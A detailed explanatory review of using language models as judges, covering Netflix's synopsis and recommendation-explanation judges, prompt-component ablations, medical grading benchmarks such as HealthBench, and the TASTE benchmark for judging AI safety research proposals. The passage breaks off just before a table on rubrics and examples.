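The figure of at least 85% is the share of the golden set's pass-or-fail labels that the judge reproduced. It isn't directly comparable to the writers' 80% agreement with one another, because matching a consensus is easier than matching another individual. If the writers' errors are independent and equally frequent, each writer matches the consensus about 89% of the time. On that assumption, the tone judge, at 87.85%, is about as good as one of Netflix's writers, and a judge at 85% is slightly worse.

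Like any agreement rate, the figure also depends on how many synopses the writers passed. Netflix does not say whether the 300 synopses it used to tune the prompts belong to the golden set. If they do, the figure is not a held-out result.

### Checking the scores against viewers' behaviour

To test whether viewers care about the things writers value, which agreement with writers can't show, Netflix compared the judge's scores with two measures of viewer behaviour. The take fraction is how often people who see a title's synopsis start watching it. The abandonment rate is how often people who start a title stop soon afterwards. It helps reveal misleading synopses, which might raise the take fraction by persuading people to start shows they don't want. Earlier A/B tests, in which Netflix gave different versions of its service to randomly chosen groups, had shown that both measures are reasonable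 short-term stand-ins for whether members keep subscribing.

A hit show attracts viewers even if its synopsis is dull, so Netflix compared synopses only with others for the same show. It tested whether higher-scoring synopses also had more starts and fewer early exits, allowing for how much the versions for each show vary. Precision and clarity were the best predictors. A weighted score combining all the criteria was also associated with more starts and fewer early exits. Netflix TechBlog says this score was designed to get the most signal from the behavioural data. If Netflix chose the weights using the same data, the score would probably predict less well for new shows.

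This evidence is observational, because Netflix lacked "clean, experimental variation" in the scores. Netflix can measure what happens when it shows people one synopsis instead of another, but two synopses differ in more than their scores. The clearer one might also name a famous actor, and the actor might be the reason people pressed play. To isolate the effect of clarity, writers would have to change only a synopsis's clarity, and Netflix would have to show each viewer one of the two versions at random.

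Netflix mainly wants to use the judge to find weak synopses weeks or months before a show's debut. A score that predicts poor performance is enough for this, whatever causes the poor performance. The evidence gives much less support for telling writers that a higher score will bring in more viewers.

### Tuning a rubric on reasons

A second Netflix team did run an experiment on viewers. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) built judges for the short messages that tell members why Netflix recommends a title, such as one describing a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*". The system wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. Kong and colleagues divide the life of its judges into four phases, which they call birth, training, deployment and monitoring.

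In the birth phase, Netflix's writing experts defined the criteria. The experts and trained raters then labelled about 900 explanations. Experts had written some of these with a known fault, a language model had generated some borderline cases, and the rest came from the real system. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than the system normally produces, because a sample with few failures can't show how well a judge catches them. Raters wrote a reason for every failure.

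The training phase uses those reasons to rewrite the rubric. Suppose a message compares a bleak war drama to a light army comedy. A rater fails it because the shows' tones have nothing in common, and the judge fails it because it is too long. The verdicts match, so a team that compared only verdicts would leave the rubric unchanged, and the judge might then pass a shorter message with the same mismatch in tone.

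Kong and colleagues' method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART), is meant to catch such cases. The judge gives each explanation a verdict and a reason. Where the judge and the rater both failed an explanation, a second model, the meta-judge, decides whether they did so for the same reason. A third model then receives the judge's wrong verdicts, along with its right verdicts for the wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric. The cycle repeats, and the software keeps the rubric with the best score on a separate set of examples:

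score = 3 × specificity + recall + reasoning agreement

Specificity, which Shankar and colleagues called coverage, is the share of bad explanations that the judge fails. Recall is the share of good explanations that it passes. Reasoning agreement is the share of bad explanations that it fails for the rater's reason. If a judge fails 80 of 100 bad explanations, 60 of them for the rater's reason, and passes 90 of 100 good ones, its score is 3 × 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.9. Specificity counts three times because members see any bad explanation that the judge passes, while the system only rewrites or drops a good one that the judge fails.

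The method depends on the meta-judge, so raters checked it by comparing 300 pairs of reasons themselves. It agreed with them 98.6% of the time. As Kong and colleagues point out, comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so this agreement is weak evidence of the main judge's accuracy. The two judges also run on the same family of models and may make the same mistakes.

To find out what the reasons add, Kong and colleagues ran the same procedure without them, so that the third model saw only the wrong verdicts. They did this for each of the three criteria that every explanation must meet, using eight random splits of the data and testing on held-out explanations. On the first criterion, tuning with reasons improved specificity more than tuning on verdicts alone, but the judge rejected more good explanations. On the second, the original rubric was already close to the best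 possible, and neither method helped much. On the third, every rubric produced from verdicts alone caught far fewer bad explanations, so the software returned to roughly the original rubric, while tuning with reasons improved specificity, reasoning agreement and, slightly, recall.

The gains in specificity are the most convincing part of this result because they rest on people's labels. The meta-judge both measures reasoning agreement and steers the tuning, so one would expect that agreement to rise. Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with other software for improving prompts, some of which might work just as well.

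### Retries, drift and the experiment on viewers

Once in use, the judge screens each explanation before it can appear. If an explanation fails, the judge's reason goes into the prompt for the next draft, so a correct verdict with the wrong reason does harm. The system allows three retries and then drops the explanation. More than 75% of explanations passed within that limit, and the whole process cost a few thousand dollars a week.

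In a test on 1,000 explanations from each of four models, three of the models got at least 80% of the possible benefit from the first three or four retries. The weakest still passed less than half the time after 12. More retries also give the judge more chances to pass a bad explanation. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of bad explanations and a model keeps producing bad ones, there is a 59% chance that one will pass within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming the judge's errors are independent. A judge's error rate on single drafts can therefore understate the error rate in the finished product.

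The monitoring phase should expose this problem, because the weekly sample of about 300 explanations includes some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. It also favours newer titles, where the judge is most likely to meet something unfamiliar. At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the label. Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each rater against those labels. An alert goes off if, on any of the three measures, the judge falls below this limit:

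limit = raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters have specificities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the judge needs at least 0.80. In a harder week the raters might score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the limit would drop to 0.50. Lowering the limit avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find difficult. But the judge could then miss half of the bad explanations without setting off an alert, in the weeks when the raters are least sure of the standard. A team that copies this rule should probably set a fixed minimum as well.

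The judge stayed above the limit in every week of the experiment, including on new titles, so nothing triggered the automatic retuning, which Kong and colleagues have tested only offline. Reading the samples was more useful than the alerts. Reviewers found comparisons between stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings, and messages that met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, the experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges to match. This makes handling criteria drift a regular part of the process and keeps raters and judges on the same guidelines.

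Good scores from a judge don't show that a feature is worth having. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using such evaluations to discard weak candidates before an experiment with real users, not to replace the experiment. Kong and colleagues ran their experiment for five weeks with tens of millions of members on Netflix's mobile app. Some members saw explanations that the judge had passed, and a control group saw none. The explanations raised viewing of titles that were new to the member by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. These are relative changes, so a 50% share of sessions ending with a play would have risen to 50.15%. Both increases were statistically significant, and Kong and colleagues consider effects of this size meaningful for a single feature.

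Unlike the comparison of synopsis scores, this is a real experiment, but it tests the explanations rather than the judge. No group saw explanations that the judge hadn't checked, so the results can't show how much of the benefit depended on it. Netflix received no complaints about the explanations' quality during the test, which is mildly reassuring, though most people who see an odd sentence in an app don't report it.

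### What each part of the prompt is worth

Both Netflix teams put a great deal of work into their rubrics, but neither reports trying a judge without one. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a judge without a rubric on essays, stories, speeches and other writing in Chinese and English. They had 36 people with a background in writing score texts by language models from 1 to 5, with nine texts for each of 200 writing tasks. Pairs of annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. Feng and colleagues then measured how often the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the annotators on which of two texts was better.

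They could remove three parts of the full prompt. The "traits" are the qualities to look for, such as structure or creativity. The "rubric", in their narrower sense of the word, describes what each range of scores means. The reference is a text for the same task, usually by a professional writer, that represents a score of 6 out of 10. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the annotators agreed.

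| Prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Without rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| Without traits | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| Without reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Every part helped on every task, and the reference helped most. Without it, the judge's verdicts on whole pieces were only a little better than chance. The smaller differences are less certain. There were 50 tasks of each kind and all the percentages are even, which suggests about 50 comparisons per cell. If so, the six points that the traits added for expanding an outline amount to three comparisons.

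The reference may also be unusually helpful here because Feng and colleagues wrote each task by working backwards from it, so it shows the judge what the task's writer had in mind. Product teams rarely have such a reference. Netflix can give its judge a script and a list of awards, but if Netflix already had an excellent synopsis for every show, it would have little need to judge the others.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests much smaller changes to a prompt that already listed general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Lail and Markham used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models. Each question has four answers, one of which is correct or clearly best. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and succeeds only if the right one scores higher than the other three.

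GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of questions with the standard prompt. Adding one sentence about what matters for that type of question raised this to 74.7% at almost no cost. For mathematics, for example, the judge was told to check whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Most of the improvement came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3.

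The same sentence did not help every model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer eight times, adding the sentence lowered its accuracy on mathematics questions from 89.0% to 75.3%, although its overall accuracy rose slightly. Lail and Markham chose their wording before collecting any data, so they did not tailor it to one model. A team that changes its judge model should therefore retest its rubric, even a one-sentence rubric.

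Averaging eight scores for each answer helped GPT-5.4 more than the extra sentence did, raising accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost. Using both raised accuracy to 83.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, had the highest accuracy when using both, reaching 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of a single round of scoring by GPT-5.4. About 70% of the benefit of averaging came from the first three scores.

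Much of that benefit came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%, because averages of eight scores match far less often than single whole-number scores. Lail and Markham therefore describe the improvement as less noise rather than better judgement. Netflix's judges pass or fail one synopsis at a time and have no ties to break, so a team with a similar design should expect less benefit from repeated scoring. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have reduced the noise without repeated scoring.

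They also tried showing the judge an answer to a different question along with its score. This raised accuracy by one or two points when the judge scored each answer once, but made no real difference when it scored each answer eight times. An example from another subject worked as well as one from the same subject, so the examples probably only helped the judge use the scale more consistently. Feng and colleagues' references answered the same task the judge was marking, which may be why they helped so much more.

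## Grading medical answers: expert criteria, reference answers and local knowledge

Feng and colleagues' judge improved most when it was given a professional's text for the same task. A doctor's knowledge is harder to supply. A judge instructed to "fail unsafe advice" can still pass a dangerous dose because its underlying model lacks information about the safe one. One remedy is for doctors to write what they know into the criteria, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chatbots, which Arora and colleagues published in May 2025.

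### Criteria written for each conversation

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A rubric criterion might require a particular fact or reward plain language, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports.

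Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user writes that her father has had chest pain for half an hour, and the rubric has four criteria:

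| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +9 | Yes |
| Advises against driving him to hospital | +5 | Yes |
| Explains what to do if he collapses | +6 | No |
| Says the pain is probably indigestion | −8 | Yes |

The answer scores (9 + 5 − 8) / (9 + 5 + 6) = 0.30. Without the remark about indigestion, it would score 0.70. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

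### How the grader compares with physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the data from this test. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pair.

The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Like kappa, it gives a low score to a judge that marks everything "met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so such a judge would be right on 77% of verdicts, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject of the conversation.

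GPT-4.1 therefore did this job about as well as another physician would. The test provides little evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Hisada and colleagues later tested newer graders on such criteria, using 997 verdicts that Japanese physicians had reached together. Nine grader set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on the same measure, while individual physicians scored 0.756 against each other. As with Netflix's golden set, matching a group's agreed verdict is easier than matching one person's, so the graders' lead is probably smaller than it looks.

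Plain accuracy is harder to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three low-cost models from autumn 2026 on a sample of HealthBench. The models agreed with the majority of physicians on 70.4% to 79.6% of verdicts, but a judge that always said "met" would do about as well if the sample has the same mix of verdicts as the full data.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the combinations. Medical uncertainty didn't explain this, though Borgohain and Mariathas had expected it to explain part of it. Disagreement was 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, and 28.0% where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Supplying the missing facts might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these categories of uncertainty explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

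### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose the answer about chest pain also recommends ten times the usual dose of aspirin. Its score stays the same because none of the four criteria mentions a dose. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in HealthBench, LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench that uses clinicians' real chats.

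They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, invented evidence and drugs the patient shouldn't take. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The answer with the error often got the same rubric score as the original. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

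Rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the specific fact that the false answer got wrong. Farrow and colleagues showed this with 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Specific criteria also narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders, because the rubric supplied facts, such as the right dose, that a grader might otherwise lack.

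This remedy works only if somebody foresees the error. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each answer's claims against outside sources, which caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both remedies also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since o3 makes mistakes of its own, but a clinic using either method would still have to check them.

### Judges that agree with the wrong people

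A judge without detailed criteria has to rely on the model's existing knowledge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with GPT-4. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field and chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while random choice would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

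Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68% and 64%. All four of GPT-4's figures are multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, the instruction raised agreement by one question in each field. A small gain is unsurprising, because the instruction gives the model no new information about dietetics or psychology.

GPT-4 agreed with untrained people much more often than with experts, at 80% in both fields. The written reasons help explain why. Experts rejected answers that were out of date or could do harm. One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such faults, and its reasons tended to repeat details from the answers and treat longer explanations as clearer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but testing a medical judge against ordinary users may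 still measure a shared bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues warned.

### What a reference answer can and cannot supply

Zheng and colleagues reduced GPT-4's mistakes in grading mathematics by giving it its own solution as a reference. That works only if the solution is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it is wrong, using questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered the questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The paper then split the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

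| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer, and using its own answer as a reference didn't help. With a reference written by a person, it judged these questions almost as well as the ones it could answer. This weakness is hard to see in the overall figure because a strong model gets most questions right. The judge is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, which are often the ones a benchmark is meant to test.

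A good reference answer can also help more than a better judge. When judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. When they compared pairs of answers instead, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. GPT-4o also scored higher on both tasks when both models had human references, so the choice of judge still matters.

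These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the analysts had the same human references as the judge when they marked the answers. But the effect on the questions GPT-4o got wrong is too large for this to explain all of it.

A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its checked answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones (kappas of 0.61 and 0.69, a difference that could be chance). References with a deliberate mistake lowered kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no reference. Mistakes also happen by accident, as in MT-Bench, where Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they checked were wrong or inconsistent. For a busy specialist, checking a model's draft is likely to be quicker than writing an answer, and it seems to be enough.

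Unlike finance questions of this kind, much medical advice has no single right answer. For example, there are many good ways to tell a patient that a test needs repeating. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that references helped on questions with a single answer but did harm on news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct summary by someone else removed 82% of that gain. The judge's task was to find errors, and it may have counted harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. Feng and colleagues' judge compared the quality of two texts instead, which may be why a reference helped there even though many different texts would have been good.

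Source material was safer to add. Kumar and colleagues tested whether three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of more than ten, could tell if claims agreed with their sources. Without the sources, the judges' accuracy averaged 57% to 59% across good and bad claims, where guessing gives 50%. With the sources, it rose to 78% to 80%. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. A medical team could therefore show the judge the relevant page of a treatment guideline instead of a model reply.

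### Criteria from another country

The right guideline depends on where the patient lives. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the new criteria with a plain translation of the old ones. In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user asked about acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.84 under the Japanese criteria but 0.51 under the translated ones, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised it for not recommending aspirin. Eighteen models answered this question three times each. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion about calling for help, but 48 met the version with the Japanese number.

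More context closed this gap, and most of the work took little of the specialists' time. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Reviewers still found a few criteria that were only superficially Japanese, including one that named a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan. More than a third of the problems reviewers corrected came from HealthBench itself, including a rubric that both rewarded and penalised advice to stop the same medicine.

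None of this would have been apparent from the overall results, because average scores rose by only 0.027 under the new criteria and the models stayed in much the same order. Criteria that are wrong for the country can leave a ranking mostly unchanged because they are equally wrong for every model. They do more harm when a developer uses the individual verdicts to decide what to fix.

### Local doctors in Rwanda

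The judges in a Rwandan study did not have criteria for each question. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) compared five AI judges with six doctors from Butaro District Hospital. Community health workers supplied the questions, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. The study reports 524 question-and-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, but each question had six answers, so there were about 3,000 responses to score.

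Doctors and AI judges scored every response from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each response separately and then discussed any scores more than a point apart. The AI judges received the full rubric and four examples of human scores.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too generous on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. The best weighted combination of judges matched the doctors on five.

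A judge's average score can match the doctors' even when they disagree about individual answers. If the doctors give two answers 5 and 3 and the judge gives them 3 and 5, the averages are identical, but the judge has scored the worse answer higher. On individual responses, the average kappa between a judge and a doctor was 0.22. Between two doctors it was 0.32, which is also low given that they had discussed their largest differences. The doctors also tended to rate answers by fellow clinicians more highly, and this bias was stronger than any judge's bias toward answers from its own model family.

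The argument for using AI judges anyway is that they cost far less than doctors. Claude was the most expensive judge, at about $0.12 per response, while the doctors were paid about $9.17, some 75 times as much. Working in Kinyarwanda raised the judges' costs by 4% to 11% and moved most of their scores further from the doctors'. The gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma but only 0.05 for Claude, and it shrank for GPT-OSS. Such a judge could help a health service rule out a clearly bad chatbot, but it shouldn't decide whether a particular answer is safe to send.

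These results look much worse than HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to the rubrics. With HealthBench's, the judge checks whether an answer contains something specific, while with the Rwandan rubric it scores a broad quality and has to work out what that means for the question. The two studies also defined a match differently, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap is due to the rubrics.

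All the judges failed on demographic bias, which the rubric described as bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. They gave almost every response a perfect score, while the doctors found bias in some of them. The judges did better on understanding of local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The doctors may also have seen bias where there was none, and the study has no independent standard for checking this.

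Williams and colleagues suggest that Rwandan clinical guidelines, facts about local diseases and worked examples with reasons might bring the judges' scores closer to the doctors', but they deliberately tested only a simple prompt. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, offers some evidence for the idea. It describes a GPT-4o judge that scored medical answers from 0 to 3. The judge's average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the prompt included examples marked by experts, and to 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines. Guidelines for Rwanda could list the treatments a rural clinic can offer. A definition and four scored examples made no difference for demographic bias, so the doctors would probably have to explain what they saw in the answers they marked down.

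## Judging AI safety research proposals: the TASTE benchmark

Until somebody carries out a research project, the opinions of experienced researchers are the main standard for judging it, because no reference work can settle which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI judges predict those opinions in AI safety research. Their benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

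Baig and colleagues built the benchmark at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They expect that if AI speeds up its own development, people may have to automate safety research so that it keeps pace. An automated researcher that picked poor projects would lose much of the time that automation was meant to save.

### How researchers scored the proposals

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and suggested questions that might have led to it. The team discarded the poor questions, added some of its own and kept 45. One is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read. A developer's benchmarks keep showing strong defences, but unfamiliar attacks get through once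 the product is in use, and the developer asks what research would help.

Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. AI models graded and filtered these over several rounds, with some human feedback, until three per question remained. This left 135 proposals of about 200 to 250 words, each with a problem, research questions, an intended result and an approach. Because models had already removed many of the proposals they considered weak, TASTE is probably harder for AI judges than an unfiltered set would be.

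Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, at first independently. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea at the level of a research fellow, and 5 an idea at the level of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Under the rubric, they were to judge the idea itself and not how well it answered the question, because the team thought all the proposals answered it well enough.

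The four researchers then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each person's revised scores with those of the other pair, who had not heard that discussion. For every five questions, the researchers had 90 minutes to work alone and 60 minutes for discussion, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were fives, the top mark.

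### How agreement rose from 53% to 77%

Before discussion, a researcher's choice between two proposals matched the other pair's choices 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts in other fields do little better. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 votes on computer science proposals from 105 researchers, who agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half.

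Discussion helped only when researchers were confident afterwards. The table shows how often their choices between two proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair of researchers.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The 68% rests on about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The rise from 59% could therefore be chance, although other results offer some further support for discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores instead, agreement was 57%, so discussion seems to have done more than cancel out random errors. All seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed with the other pair more often on those than on their solo preferences.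 But for the researcher who gave more than half of those strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

The next filter kept only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left just 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions, which is possible because the overall scores share one scale. For those pairs, the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

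Together the filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals address different questions in 74 of these pairs and the same question in the other 18. Agreement on this final set was 77%.

Estimating the 77% took an extra step, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team instead drew one score at random for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. Suppose that person gave a proposal on prompt injection a 4 and one on monitoring a 2. Two other researchers gave the first proposal 4 and 2, and two more gave the second 3 and 2. The draw has four equally likely results:

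| Score drawn for prompt injection | Score drawn for monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Agrees with the label |
| 4 | 2 | Agrees with the label |
| 2 | 3 | Disagrees |
| 2 | 2 | Tie, left out |

Agreement on this pair would be two out of three, or 67%. The 77% figure covers the 85 pairs where such draws gave at least one result other than a tie.

The more usual method counts only researchers who scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs. The figure is higher partly because some people mark more strictly than others. In the example, the 3 for monitoring might come from a generous marker who would have given the prompt-injection proposal a 5. Mixing two people's scores makes that difference in strictness look like a disagreement about quality, so the team thinks 77% is slightly too low. But with 50 pairs, the 83% has a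 margin of error of about ten points, so the gap between the methods could be chance.

Other checks suggest that 77% may be too high. The team chose its filters partly by seeing which ones raised agreement in the same data. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. The team also collected judgements from only four of the ten researchers on 24 more questions, with proposals generated in a slightly different way. Agreement on those questions was much lower, and the team left them out. The filters still need a test on new questions with new researchers.

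### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
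| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unfamiliarity with earlier work and uncertainty about the question make up 37% of the total. A conversation can clear these up, and so could better-written proposals or more time to read. The first two causes, at 44%, can remain even after careful reading. Two researchers may still expect different results from the same experiment, or care more about different things.

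In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. She narrowed the gap between her scores for the two proposals, but neither researcher changed their ranking. Their disagreement resembles the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless, and a longer conversation might not have settled it.

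Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects give researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities. This should reduce gaps in knowledge and perhaps some differences in expectations, but specialists can still disagree about what matters.

### How the models did

The judge's prompt contained the researchers' rubric, some background about the researchers and a pair of proposals. The judge had to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher and give a probability. Baig and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and took the proposal with the higher average probability as the judge's choice.

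Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%, behind Fable 5 at 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest general models, did worse, scoring 51% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%, and the average for all 19 models was 52%.

With 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. For a model that scores 60%, the usual calculation is:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

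95% margin of error = 1.96 × 0.051 ≈ 0.10

Fable's true accuracy could therefore plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs, or 368. The real margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent, but a judge that misreads one proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong.

Fable's first place is also weak evidence of taste because the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Its lead also depends on how the prompt is worded. When the prompt asked for the judge's own opinion instead of a prediction, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable stayed at 60%.

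The gap between Fable and the researchers on the full benchmark is larger than chance would easily explain. The gap is less clear on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, where Fable scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. Noisy labels explain only a small part of the models' low scores. Even on the 63 pairs where most comparisons with other researchers supported the label, Fable got only 64% right and Kimi K3 57%.

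AI judges did better in Chen and colleagues' Ideation Arena, where the best of 14 judges matched the experts' preferences on overall quality 72.6% of the time. The proposals there came from 14 models and five kinds of research agent, some much stronger than others. TASTE's proposals all came from one model and had been through several rounds of selection, so they probably had fewer obvious differences.

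### Effort, rubric and examples

More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It improved by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Fable's gain is more likely to be real because it appeared in both, although both tests used the same 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether the rubric and examples of the researchers' judgements helped the judges. For the examples, a judge saw the proposals for 30 questions with the researchers' scores, rankings and comments, then judged pairs of proposals from the other 15. The table gives accuracy in percent.

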